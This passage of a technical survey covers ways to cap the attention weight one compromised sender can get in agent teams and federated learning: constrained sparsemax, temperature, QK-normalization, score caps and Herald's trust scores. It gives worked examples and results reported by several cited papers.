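In the example, a threshold of 0.3 gives 0.9 for the first sender, which the ceiling reduces to 0.5. The same threshold gives 0.5 for the second and a negative number for the third, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Normalization | Score 1.2 | Score 0.8 | Score −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
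| Constrained softmax, $u = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Constrained sparsemax, $u = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An algorithm that Pardalos and Kovoor published in 1990 computes constrained sparsemax in time proportional to $n$. As $\tau$ rises, each sender's weight stays at its ceiling until $\tau$ reaches $s_j - u_j$, then falls to zero at $s_j$. The algorithm sets $\tau$ to the median of these values across all senders, checks whether the weights sum to more or less than one, discards the values on the wrong side of the median, and repeats with the rest.

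In both methods, raising one sender's score never raises another sender's weight, which is the premise of the $2uV$ bound. A higher score can only raise $\tau$ in constrained sparsemax, and can only lower $c\,p_j$ for the other senders in constrained softmax. The bound therefore holds for both methods if value vectors have length at most $V$.

In the earlier case, an honest sender has a score of 4 and a compromised one has a score of 8. Suppose the other six teammates score 0 and the ceiling is 0.3. Constrained softmax first caps the compromised sender's weight at 0.3. The honest sender would then get 0.63 of the remaining 0.7, so its weight is also capped at 0.3, and the other six get 0.067 each. Constrained sparsemax gives the same weights. If the honest sender reports 1, the compromised sender −1 and the others 0, the aggregate is 0, compared with −0.96 under ordinary softmax.

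A compromised sender can therefore still cancel an honest report, but can no longer replace it with its own. The receiver would also get an aggregate of 0 if nobody had found anything, so its own observations are likely to decide the action.

### How the ceiling affects training

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each score in the direction that reduces a training loss. Write $g_j$ for the rate at which the loss changes with sender $j$'s weight. Under constrained sparsemax, the rate at which the loss changes with sender $j$'s score is

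$$g_j - m$$

if its weight lies strictly between zero and its ceiling, and 0 otherwise. Here $m$ is the average of $g$ over all the senders in between. Ordinary sparsemax follows the same rule without the ceilings.

For constrained softmax, the solution above implies that senders below their ceilings behave like a smaller softmax that shares out whatever weight is left. Differentiating it gives

$$a_j\,(g_j - m)$$

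for those senders and 0 for any sender held at its ceiling, where $m$ is now the average of $g$ weighted by $a_j$. Computing the gradients takes time proportional to $n$ in this case. Constrained sparsemax can be faster, because it skips every sender with a weight of zero.

These gradients can all be zero. In the example with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), every sender is at a limit. The second sender's score could fall from 0.8 to 0.3, or rise indefinitely, without changing any of the weights, so that training step provides no information about the scores. The gradients are also zero when only one sender is between the limits, because the average $m$ is then that sender's own $g_j$. Constrained softmax still provides a gradient in the same example, where raising the second sender's score by 0.1 moves about 0.01 of the weight to it from the third.

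Being held at the ceiling does little harm to a decisive sender. Its value vector still enters the aggregate with weight $u$, so training can keep improving the content of its messages. Only its score stops receiving a training signal, and a higher score would not increase its weight anyway.

A weight of zero is a more serious problem because neither the message's score nor its content then receives any gradient from that receiver. A teammate whose messages are rarely useful may therefore never learn to send the one that matters. Constrained softmax avoids this by giving every sender some weight. This is a good reason to prefer it for teams that depend on rare reports, at least during training, even though uninformed teammates also get a little weight.

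Malaviya and colleagues also derive gradients for the ceilings, which would let a network learn them. A designer concerned with security should keep the ceilings fixed, because ordinary training includes only honest senders. The gradient therefore raises the ceiling of any capped sender whose message is more useful than average, without accounting for the risk of doing so.

### Spare weight and the null option

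If $n$ senders have the same weight ceiling $u$, then $u$ must be at least $1/n$ for their weights to sum to one. At $u = 1/n$, all weights are equal and attention becomes plain averaging. At $u = 1$, there is no restriction. In between, at least $1/u$ senders must have nonzero weight. A ceiling of 0.3 requires at least four, so a decisive sender always shares the average with at least three others, even under constrained sparsemax.

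Lost messages can make a workable ceiling impossible to satisfy. If only two of eight messages arrive, a ceiling of 0.3 allows them at most 0.6 of the weight in total, so the weights cannot sum to 1. The receiver could raise the ceiling to $1/m$ when $m$ messages arrive, but then a compromised sender could raise its own ceiling to 1 by jamming the other seven radio links.

A null option solves both problems if it has no ceiling and no sender can change its score or content. When two messages arrive, each gets at most 0.3 and the null option gets at least 0.4. If a compromised sender jams all the others, its message still gets at most 0.3.

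The null option also allows ceilings below $1/n$, which a high-gain policy may need. With a ceiling of 0.1, eight senders together get at most 0.8 of the weight, and the null option gets at least 0.2.

Capping each softmax weight at the ceiling $u$ and giving the leftover weight to the null option keeps every sender within the ceiling, but it lets one sender move weight from its teammates to the null option. Suppose the null option's content is 0, the ceiling is 0.3, seven honest senders report 1, and an eighth sender has almost no weight. The aggregate is 1. If the eighth sender then reports −1 with an enormous score, softmax gives it nearly all of the weight and leaves the honest senders almost none. The ceiling cuts the eighth sender's weight to 0.3, and the other 0.7 goes to the null option. The aggregate falls to −0.3, a shift of 1.3, although $2uV$ is only 0.6.

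The shortcut breaks the premise that no other entry gains weight when one sender raises its score. To keep the bound, the null option must have its own score and be included in the constrained normalization. If its score equals those of the honest senders in this example, constrained softmax moves the aggregate from 0.875 to about 0.31, a shift of 0.56. With a very low score, the null option gets almost no weight until the senders reach their ceilings. A higher score makes the receiver more cautious towards all of its teammates.

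The null option's content can be a vector of zeros, which shrinks the aggregate when little trusted information is available, or the receiver's own encoded observation. TarMAC already includes the receiver's own message in the average, so a designer could exempt that message from the ceiling and use it as the null option. Either vector must be no longer than $V$ for the bound to apply.

### Ceilings in machine translation

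Malaviya and colleagues wanted to stop translation systems from repeating some words and dropping others, not to defend against attackers. In their systems, attention averages over the words of the source sentence each time the network produces a word of the translation. A system that keeps attending to the same source word may translate it twice.

Their ceilings limit the total attention that a source word can receive over the whole translation. Each word starts with a credit, known as its fertility, and its ceiling at each step is the credit it has left. In their example, three source words start with a credit of 1 each, and the scores at the first step are the 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2 used above. Constrained sparsemax gives weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0), which leaves credits of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. At the second step, the scores are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights are (0.3, 0.7, 0), which uses up the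 first two words' credit. The third word therefore receives the full weight of 1 at the third step.

A cumulative ceiling is therefore a poor defence for a team. A compromised sender could save all its credit for the one decision that matters. With a credit of 2 or 3, as in some of the experiments, it could take all of the weight two or three times. An honest teammate who had sent several useful reports might have no credit left for the next one.

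To keep the weights feasible, Malaviya and colleagues added a "sink" token with unlimited credit to the end of each source sentence. Without it, a translation could not be longer than the total credit of the source words. The sink token works as a null option, which a team that loses messages needs for the same reason.

They compared the four normalizations on translation into English from German, Japanese and Romanian, with training sets of about 150,000 to 560,000 sentence pairs. The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better:

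| Normalization | German | Japanese | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.51 | 20.36 | 29.67 |
| Sparsemax | 29.73 | 21.28 | 29.97 |
| Constrained softmax | 29.39 | 20.71 | 29.39 |
| Constrained sparsemax | 29.85 | 21.31 | 29.77 |

The differences are small, and most of the improvement over softmax came from sparsity. Adding ceilings to sparsemax raised the score by 0.12 points in German and 0.03 in Japanese, but lowered it by 0.20 in Romanian. Adding them to softmax lowered the score in two of the three languages.

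The ceilings had a larger effect on repetition, the problem they were meant to solve. On a measure of repeated words, where lower is better, ordinary sparsemax scored 3.18 in German and 13.09 in Japanese, while constrained sparsemax scored 2.67 and 11.40. For designers of agent teams, the useful finding is that networks can be trained with hard ceilings and perform about as well as without them. The researchers noticed no slowdown, even though the constrained methods ran on CPUs while the rest of the network ran on GPUs.

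### FedLAW

A more recent method does use ceilings for security, although it averages updates to a model instead of messages between agents. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server, which averages the updates. A malicious client can send a false update.

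*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedLAW, a system in which the server learns how much weight to give each client's update while it trains the model. The server scores each client by combining the client's previous weight, how well its update agrees with the weighted average of the others, and how large an error the client reports. It keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the remaining weights to zero. It then uses constrained sparsemax to project the scores it kept onto the set of valid weights under a ceiling.

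If at most $b$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the stated rule is to keep $n - b$ clients and set the ceiling to

$$t = \frac{1}{n - b}$$

With a ceiling of $1/(n - b)$, the weights of the $n - b$ clients that the server keeps can sum to one only if every weight equals the ceiling, as Parsa and colleagues prove. The server therefore selects clients and gives them equal weight. The experiments used a slightly looser ceiling. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the server kept 120 and set the ceiling to 1/110, or about 0.009.

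The rule doesn't transfer well to small teams. With eight senders, one of them compromised, it caps each sender's weight at 1/7, or 0.143, so even a decisive sender would get barely more than the 0.125 it gets from plain averaging. This is less of a problem in federated learning, because the goal is a broad consensus and the server rarely needs to follow one client.

The researchers tested five attacks. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients train on false labels, and in the inverse-gradient attack they reverse the direction of their updates. The backdoor attack adds a black square to training images and gives them random labels. The double attack reverses updates and adds random noise to the model. In the LIE attack ("Little Is Enough"), malicious clients send the average of all the updates plus a small deviation, so that their updates look ordinary.

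The table gives the percent accuracy of a model that recognizes handwritten digits in the hardest setting for this task, where 40% of the clients were malicious and the images of each digit were concentrated in one group of clients.

| Attack | FedLAW | Best competing defence | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 87.5 | 87.5 | 56.1 |
| Inverse gradient | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
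| Double | 87.5 | 85.5 | 68.3 |
| LIE | 70.1 | 82.7 | 84.2 |

FedLAW matched or beat the other defences against four of the attacks. Under the inverse-gradient attack, the undefended model did no better than guessing among ten digits. But against LIE, FedLAW was 14 points worse than no defence. On a harder image task with ten classes, FedLAW again did worse than no defence, scoring 28.3% compared with 33.0%.

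Parsa and colleagues argue that updates this close to honest ones can do little harm, partly because the ceiling limits each client. The undefended result supports the claim that such updates do little harm. A likely reason for FedLAW's loss is that its scores reward agreement, which the forged updates imitate well. If the server keeps all 80 malicious clients and discards honest ones, the malicious clients can hold up to 80/110 (73%) of the weight, compared with 40% in a plain average of equal clients. A ceiling on each client can't prevent this when so many are malicious.

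No reported test isolates the effect of the ceiling. The researchers varied only the step size of FedLAW's weight updates, and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also compared FedLAW with a version that scored clients by their reported errors alone, but both versions had the ceiling. The ceiling probably had little effect in most of the experiments, because the weights of malicious clients soon fell to nearly zero, far below 0.009.

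The ceiling should matter most when attackers can't be identified from their scores. In one additional experiment, malicious clients reversed their updates and reported errors slightly lower than those of honest clients. Their average weight took about 22 to 28 rounds to fall below 0.0001, and until then the ceiling strictly limited each client's weight. Under the double attack in the table's setting, FedLAW still missed about 19% of the malicious clients at the end, or roughly 15 clients, which the ceiling restricted to about 14% of the total weight. Running the same attacks with the ceiling raised to 1, and the scores and number of clients unchanged, would show how much FedLAW's accuracy depends on the ceiling.

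## Temperature and limits on score size

Constrained softmax needs a new normalization, with its own algorithm and gradients. Using a temperature is simpler because the receiver only has to divide every score by a number $T$ before applying ordinary softmax. A higher $T$ shrinks the differences between scores, which makes the weights more equal.

Temperature alone does not cap a sender's attention weight, because a compromised sender can offset a higher temperature by sending a key with a larger norm. In a team of eight at $T = 10$, a sender whose score is 4 above those of seven equally scored rivals has a weight of only 0.18. With a lead of 40, its weight is 0.89, the same as a lead of 4 gives at $T = 1$.

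Training can cancel a tenfold increase in temperature by making queries ten times as long. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, for inputs of a given size, the norms of the matrices that produce the queries and keys limit the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Sharp attention therefore requires large norms, but nothing in ordinary training stops them from growing.

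### The temperature that enforces a ceiling

Suppose a design keeps every score between $-B$ and $B$. A sender's weight rises with its own score and falls as the others' scores rise. Its largest weight therefore occurs at a corner of the range of allowed scores, a fact that *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also uses to bound attention weights. At that corner the sender scores $B$ and its $n-1$ rivals all score $-B$, which gives

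$$a_{\max} = \frac{e^{B/T}}{e^{B/T} + (n-1)e^{-B/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2B/T}}$$

Setting this equal to the ceiling $u$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{2B}{\ln\dfrac{u(n-1)}{1-u}}$$

With $n = 8$, $B = 5$ and $u = 0.3$, the fraction inside the logarithm is $2.1/0.7 = 3$, so $T = 10/\ln 3$, or about 9.1. The formula works for any ceiling $u$ between $1/n$ and 1. If value vectors have length at most $V$, the $2uV$ bound on influence applies.

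When scores are limited to between $-B$ and $B$, the largest possible ratio between two senders' weights depends only on $B/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. Scores between −5 and 5 at $T = 9.1$ allow the same range of weights as scores between −0.55 and 0.55 at $T = 1$. In both cases, one sender's weight can be at most about three times another's.

The disadvantage of temperature is that it changes every weight, including those far below the ceiling. The table compares temperature with constrained softmax at $T = 1$ when one sender has a higher score than seven others, whose scores are equal.

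| Lead in score | Ceiling of 0.3 at $T = 1$ | No ceiling, $T = 9.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A lead of 1 normally gives a weight of 0.28, which the ceiling does not change. At $T = 9.1$, the same lead gives a weight of 0.14, only slightly more than an equal share.

Relying on temperature instead of a hard ceiling makes it harder for the team to follow a decisive sender. In the earlier search for a target, the receiver's own observations favoured west, and its preference for west over east was $1 - Lz$, where $z$ is the aggregate and $L$ is the policy's gain. If the decisive sender has a lead of 4, the receiver turns east once $L$ exceeds about 3.3 under the hard ceiling, but $L$ must exceed 5.5 at $T = 9.1$. The worst-case shift in the aggregate is 0.6 in both designs, so the higher gain also lets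 a compromised sender change the receiver's preference more.

Training with the temperature in place can recover some of this loss. If a decisive sender learns to score 5 and uninformed teammates learn to score −5, the decisive sender gets the full 0.3. But when several teammates have useful information, even perfect training can't recover all of it. If two of the eight teammates score 5 and the rest score −5, the two hold a combined weight of 0.6 under the hard ceiling but 0.5 at $T = 9.1$. With three informed teammates, the combined weight is 0.9 under the hard ceiling and 0.64 at $T = 9.1$.

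During training, temperature has the advantage that every sender keeps a weight of at least 1/22 (0.045), so none loses its training signal as it would with a weight of zero. However, dividing the scores by $T$ also divides their gradients by $T$, which weakens the signal to the scores.

A higher temperature also reduces the effect of small score errors. *Conic Certification* shows that the absolute changes in all the softmax weights add up to at most half the range of the score changes. If one sender raises its score by $\delta$ and the others keep theirs, the increase in its weight is half of that total, so it is at most $\delta/4$, or $\delta/(4T)$ with temperature $T$. A one-point error in one sender's score therefore changes its weight by at most 0.25 at $T = 1$ and 0.027 at $T = 9.1$. This helps against noise, but an attacker can still choose the highest score allowed.

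Lost messages weaken the guarantee. If only two of the eight messages arrive, one can have three times the weight of the other, giving it 0.75 of the total. The receiver can keep the ceiling at 0.3 by treating each missing message as a vector of zeros with a score of $-B$. These placeholders act as a null option, so an attacker can't push a message's weight above the ceiling by jamming the other radio links.

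### How to bound the scores

A dot-product score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, divided by the square root of the number of entries $d$. If queries are no longer than $R_q$ and keys no longer than $R_k$, then every score lies between $-B$ and $B$ with

$$B = \frac{R_qR_k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

as *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) points out. For TarMAC's keys, with both vectors at length 4, this gives $B = 4$.

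Query-key normalization, or QK-Norm, is the usual way to fix the lengths of queries and keys. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of $\sqrt{d}$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain, which is separate from the policy's gain $L$. A sender can no longer raise its score by doubling its key, because normalization removes the factor of two.

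The technique is common in current language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists it in the architecture of a family of models with up to 31 billion parameters, and Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, note that OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 also use it. These models use it to keep training stable, since very large scores push softmax into a region where the model learns poorly. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the same reason for using it. Hu and colleagues' Herald system for agent teams also normalizes its keys.

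A bound that is good enough for stable training can still be far too loose to limit one sender's share. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) gives the bound for normalized attention as

$$B = \max_i |g_i|\,\sqrt{d}$$

where $g_i$ is the product of the query gain and the key gain for entry $i$. Its experiments used small language models with 64 numbers per key. When all gains started at 2, $B$ was 32 at the start of training and between 33 and 52 at the end. When they started at 1, it rose from 8 to between 20 and 37. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) likewise reports that the largest score in a normalized model grew early in training before levelling off, and attributes the growth to the gains.

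With $B = 33$, a team of eight would need a temperature of 60 to cap each message's weight at 0.3. At that temperature, a message that scored 4 higher than all the others would get a weight of 0.13, barely more than the equal share of 0.125. A designer who wants a ceiling should therefore fix the gains before training. The simplest version drops the gains and uses the cosine between query and key, multiplied by 0.55, as the score. With eight senders, this keeps each message's weight at or below 0.3.

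If a team already has learned gains, the receiver can calculate a tighter bound for each decision. The highest score its current query can produce with any normalized key is the length of the vector with entries $g_i q_i$, where $q$ is the normalized query before gains. This length never exceeds the general bound and is usually well below it. The receiver can use it as $B$ and adjust $T$ at every step.

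Normalizing only the keys is not enough to limit a sender's weight, because a receiver with a very long query could still give one sender nearly all of it. Tao and colleagues describe the length of the query as an inverse temperature, since a longer query concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring senders. In TarMAC the query comes from the receiver's memory, which includes earlier messages, so a compromised sender might be able to lengthen it.

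Fixing the length of keys prevents honest senders from using a long key to mark a message as urgent. To test whether language models use key length, Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between texts while keeping each key's direction. Prediction loss rose by 0.188 in a model with ordinary attention and by 0.00012 in one with QK-Norm. The ordinary model relied on key lengths, but a model with QK-Norm can learn to do without them. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight tasks was 55.9% with ordinary attention and 55.5% with QK-Norm.

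Their own method, QK-MAP, keeps the information in another form. It first turns each input into sines and cosines, whose combined length is constant, and then applies the query and key matrices. A larger input changes the pattern of the key but can't make its length grow indefinitely. This limits the score of any message, although the limit again depends on learned matrices.

### Capping scores

The receiver can also cap the scores directly. A hard cap replaces any score above $B$ with $B$ and any score below $-B$ with $-B$. A soft cap replaces each score $s$ with a value such as $B\tanh(s/B)$, which approaches the same limits smoothly, so training still gets a small gradient near them.

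Score caps in language models are usually far too high to limit attention weights. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested a cap of 50, a value used in several training reports to avoid numerical overflow, and found that it almost never took effect on texts of 1,024 tokens. At $T = 1$, one sender among eight can still receive a weight indistinguishable from 1 under this cap.

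*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) explains that a different method, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key matrices whenever scores exceed a threshold during training. QK-Clip responds to scores that have already occurred, so it doesn't limit the score a sender can get after training by using a key longer than any the network has seen.

Capping scores at the level of honest senders' scores helps even at $T = 1$. In the earlier case, an honest sender scored 4, a compromised one scored 8 and six others scored 0, which gave the honest report a weight of 0.018. With a cap of 4, the honest and compromised senders have equal scores and each gets a weight of 0.47. If the honest sender reports 1 and the compromised one reports −1, the aggregate is 0, so the compromised sender can only cancel the honest report, as under a hard ceiling. Without a cap, at $T = 9.1$, the honest sender's weight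 is 0.16 and the compromised sender's is 0.24, but the aggregate is only −0.09.

The cap on scores is less effective when no teammate has found anything. If a compromised sender scores 4 and the other seven score 0, the compromised sender still gets 0.89 of the weight, and the receiver follows it. Preventing this also requires a higher temperature or a hard ceiling on the weight.

### Dilution in larger teams

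At a fixed temperature, a sender's weight also depends on how many teammates it competes with. The table gives the weight of a sender that is 4 points ahead of all the others:

| Number of senders | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | $T = 9.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A message that dominates the average in a team of eight gets almost no weight in a team of 100 at $T = 2$, even though its score is the same.

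Veličković and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for softmax with bounded scores. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between

$$\frac{e^{-\delta/T}}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{\delta/T}}{n}$$

For scores between −5 and 5 at $T = 9.1$, these limits are $1/(3n)$ and $3/n$, so with 100 senders, no sender can get a weight above 0.03. Veličković and colleagues also trained an attention layer to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, its weights were sharply concentrated on the right item, but they became more nearly equal as the researchers repeatedly doubled the set size.

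A fixed temperature can stop working as the number of candidates grows. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested this with the card game SET, where the task was to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a valid set with a card in hand. The candidates are pairs of cards, so their number grows quickly as cards are added. With attention weights set by hand, a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, and one tuned for 32 failed from 256. Both failed because the right candidate's lead in score, divided by the temperature, must exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature at that rate, the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

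Other work uses the same correction. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among many to the spreading of softmax weights, and one remedy it studies is to multiply scores by a constant times $\log n$. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes this scaling as a way to counter "attention fading". By contrast, entmax need not spread its weights at all. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the top scores lead the rest by enough, the weights stay the same however many low-scoring entries are added, which also holds when the leading score belongs to an attacker's message.

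A logarithmic correction fits a weight ceiling well, because the temperature formula already has $n$ inside a logarithm. With $B = 5$ and a ceiling of 0.3, it gives:

| Number of senders | Temperature needed | Weight with a lead of 10 | Weight with a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

In a team of 100, a decisive sender can still reach the ceiling, but only if its score is the maximum and every other sender's is the minimum. If the gap between the scores is half as large, its weight is 0.06. Large teams therefore depend much more on training that separates informative messages from uninformative ones.

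Reusing one team's temperature for a smaller team can also let a sender's weight exceed the ceiling. A temperature of 2.7 limits each weight to 0.3 among 100 senders but allows a weight of 0.86 among eight.

### More competitors, worse ranking

Dilution describes the case where the decisive sender still has the highest score. In a larger team, at least one uninformed teammate is also more likely to outscore the decisive sender by chance. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, studied this in four language models. They gave each model a question and one supporting fact, then added irrelevant text, up to about 4,000 tokens, without changing the fact.

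The fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking, received less total weight, and appeared less often among the 64 highest-weighted tokens. Each irrelevant token became less likely to outrank the fact, but there were so many more irrelevant tokens that more of them ranked above it in total. The models' answer loss rose in all four cases.

Their theory explains the arithmetic. If each of $n-1$ uninformed teammates has a probability $p$ of outscoring one decisive sender, that sender's expected position in the ranking is

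$$1 + (n-1)p$$

If each other teammate has probability $p = 0.05$ of scoring higher than the decisive sender, that sender's expected rank is 1.35 in a team of eight and about 6 in a team of 100. Changing the temperature can't improve this rank, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A higher temperature narrows the gap in weight between the decisive sender and those ranked above it, but it also gives more weight to everyone ranked below.

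Mudarisov and colleagues also derive how many entries share most of the weight when scores are independent and follow a normal distribution. In a very large group, the fraction of senders needed to account for 90% of the weight approaches

$$\Phi(1.28 - \sigma/T)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 2$, the top 24% of senders hold 90% of the weight at $T = 1$. The figure rises to 61% at $T = 2$ and 86% at $T = 9.1$. Real messages are rarely independent, since neighbouring agents often observe the same things, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how quickly temperature turns attention into plain averaging.

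### Temperature as a defence in image recognition

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested the use of temperature to stop one entry from dominating in image classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches and combine them with attention. They compared DeiT-small, one such classifier, with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size that they trained in the same way. A network's fooling rate is the percentage of images it gets wrong after a change, out of those that both networks originally classified correctly.

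| Change to the image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 96 patches | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial change to 1 patch | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial changes to 2 patches | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial changes to 4 patches | 100% | 87.2% |

Attention was better at ignoring ordinary damage but worse at resisting an attack. An agent team may likewise give little weight to messages from a broken sensor but a lot to messages that a compromised teammate has designed to attract it. A test with random faults would then make the team look more secure than it is.

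Gu and colleagues then divided the attention scores by a temperature above 1, a method they call smoothed attention. It lowered the fooling rate at every temperature they tried and rarely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The gain was tiny for Swin Transformers, which were already about as robust as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because Swin restricts attention to small groups of patches, so a single patch has less influence on the whole image.

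Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. They claim without proof that smoothing always brings the attacked output closer to the clean output, which comes from ordinary, unsmoothed attention. This fails when there is no attack, because the unsmoothed output then equals the clean output and smoothing can't reduce an error of zero.

Suppose a decisive sender in the team of eight reports 1 with a lead of 4 and the others report 0. Raising the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ lowers the aggregate from 0.89 to 0.51, so smoothing introduces an error of 0.37 even though all eight senders are honest.

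The inequality does hold for a strong attack on the weights. If one of the uninformed senders is compromised, reports −1 and raises its score to 8, the aggregate falls to −0.96 at $T = 1$ and −0.69 at $T = 2$. Smoothing therefore reduces the error, relative to the clean value of 0.89, from 1.85 to 1.58.

Smoothing can also make an attack worse, even measured against the clean output at the same temperature. If the compromised sender keeps its low score of 0 and only changes its report from 0 to −1, the aggregate moves by 0.016 at $T = 1$ and by 0.069 at $T = 2$, because the higher temperature gives more weight to low-scoring senders. A hard ceiling has the same drawback when the decisive sender exceeds it, because the weight removed from that sender goes to the others.

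### Later evidence

In a more recent study, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) applied a temperature to the softmax at the output of image classification networks, rather than to the softmax that computes attention weights. They divided the class scores by the temperature only during training and returned to a temperature of 1 for testing. Their results therefore don't directly show how temperature affects attention weights, even though one of their networks uses attention internally.

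The reported gains also depend heavily on the attack. On a ten-class image task, raising the training temperature from 1 to 50 increased a ResNet50's accuracy from 0% to 93% under a standard attack, but only from 19% to 36% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Xuan and colleagues explain that the standard attack searches for any wrong class, and the higher temperature leaves it without a clear direction. They say the higher temperature doesn't protect against attacks that aim for a particular class.

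The same caution applies to smoothed attention. Gu and colleagues used an attack that increases the classification error, which mostly changes content. Lovisotto and colleagues designed one that raises the attention scores directly. On one large classifier with ordinary attention, a patch covering 0.17% of the image reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 13.2% when the attack targeted only the classification error, and to 1.9% when it also targeted the scores. A convincing test of temperature in a team would need an attack that targets the scores.

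Having many competing entries offers little protection when scores are unbounded. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked an object detector whose attention combines at least 625 entries. They raised the score of one entry in the first attention layer, without using the detector's output to guide the attack, and reduced the detector's average precision from 54.4 to 2.1.

They then studied when one entry can capture attention, using random inputs and simple query and key matrices. The attacker had to give its entry at least 0.99 of the weight for 95% of the queries, while changing each number in its input by no more than $\varepsilon$. Three conditions reduced the change it needed:

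- larger query and key matrices;
- longer queries and keys;
- inputs whose average is far from zero.

The last condition separates queries and keys into distant clusters, so a key that moves towards the queries becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

In their setup, a short calculation shows how the conditions combine. If the matrices multiply every input number by $w$ (with opposite signs for queries and keys), the inputs have mean $\mu$ and each vector has $d$ numbers, then changing every number by $\varepsilon$ raises the attacker's score by about

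$$w^2\mu\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon$$

To capture 0.99 of the weight among eight otherwise equal entries, one entry's score must exceed the others by $T\ln 693$, or about $6.5T$. With $w = \mu = 1$ and $d = 64$, the attacker needs $\varepsilon$ of about 0.8 at $T = 1$ and 7.4 at $T = 9.1$. Doubling $w$ reduces both values of $\varepsilon$ to a quarter.

A ninefold increase can defeat an attacker who can only alter pixels within a fixed range, but a compromised teammate that can send any vector can overcome it by sending a larger one, unless the receiver normalizes the keys or caps the scores.

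## Designs that limit both a message's weight and its content

Normalizing keys stops a compromised sender from gaining weight with a longer key, but the sender can still attach a longer value vector to whatever weight it has. Hu and colleagues' Herald system limits both in the attention layer it uses to detect false messages, but the policy still combines the accepted messages with ordinary softmax.

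### How Herald checks a message

Herald is a module that developers add to each agent of an already trained team. It replaces lost messages with predictions and rejects messages that look manipulated. Each message has 33 fields, 32 for the sender's internal state and one for its last action, and every field takes one of a fixed set of categories.

When a message arrives, the receiver predicts the message's fields from its record of the team and its own latest message. A classifier then gives the message a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how improbable the received fields were and how uncertain the prediction was, since a surprising message means little if the receiver had no firm expectation.

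The receiver then compares the message with the others that arrived at the same step, using a small attention layer. The message under examination supplies the query $q$. Every other message, including the receiver's own, supplies a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. If $t_j$ is the trust score of message $j$, its score and weight are

$$s_j = q \cdot k_j + \ln t_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

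A learned function turns the weighted sum of the value vectors into a correction that raises or lowers the trust score of the message being examined. Herald accepts the message if the corrected score reaches a threshold, which was 0.5 in training.

Four features limit what one message can contribute to that sum:

- Queries and keys have a fixed length, so a longer key doesn't raise the score.
- No value vector can be longer than a set maximum $V$.
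- Adding $\ln t_j$ to the score multiplies $e^{q \cdot k_j}$ by $t_j$, so a message with a trust score of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a fully trusted one.
- The 1 in the denominator works as a null option with a score of 0 and no content, and it takes some of the weight even when only one message is available.

If queries and keys have length 1, then $q \cdot k_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them and is at most 1. Trust is also at most 1, so $e^{s_j}$ is at most $e$, or about 2.72. If no other message counts, the largest possible weight is

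$$\frac{e}{1+e} \approx 0.73$$

In Herald, the receiver's own message always has a trust score of 1 and adds at least $e^{-1}$ to the denominator. This lowers the maximum weight of a teammate's message to $e/(1 + e + e^{-1})$, or about 0.67. The maximum is 0.50 for a message with a trust score of 0.5, and 0.17 for a score of 0.1.

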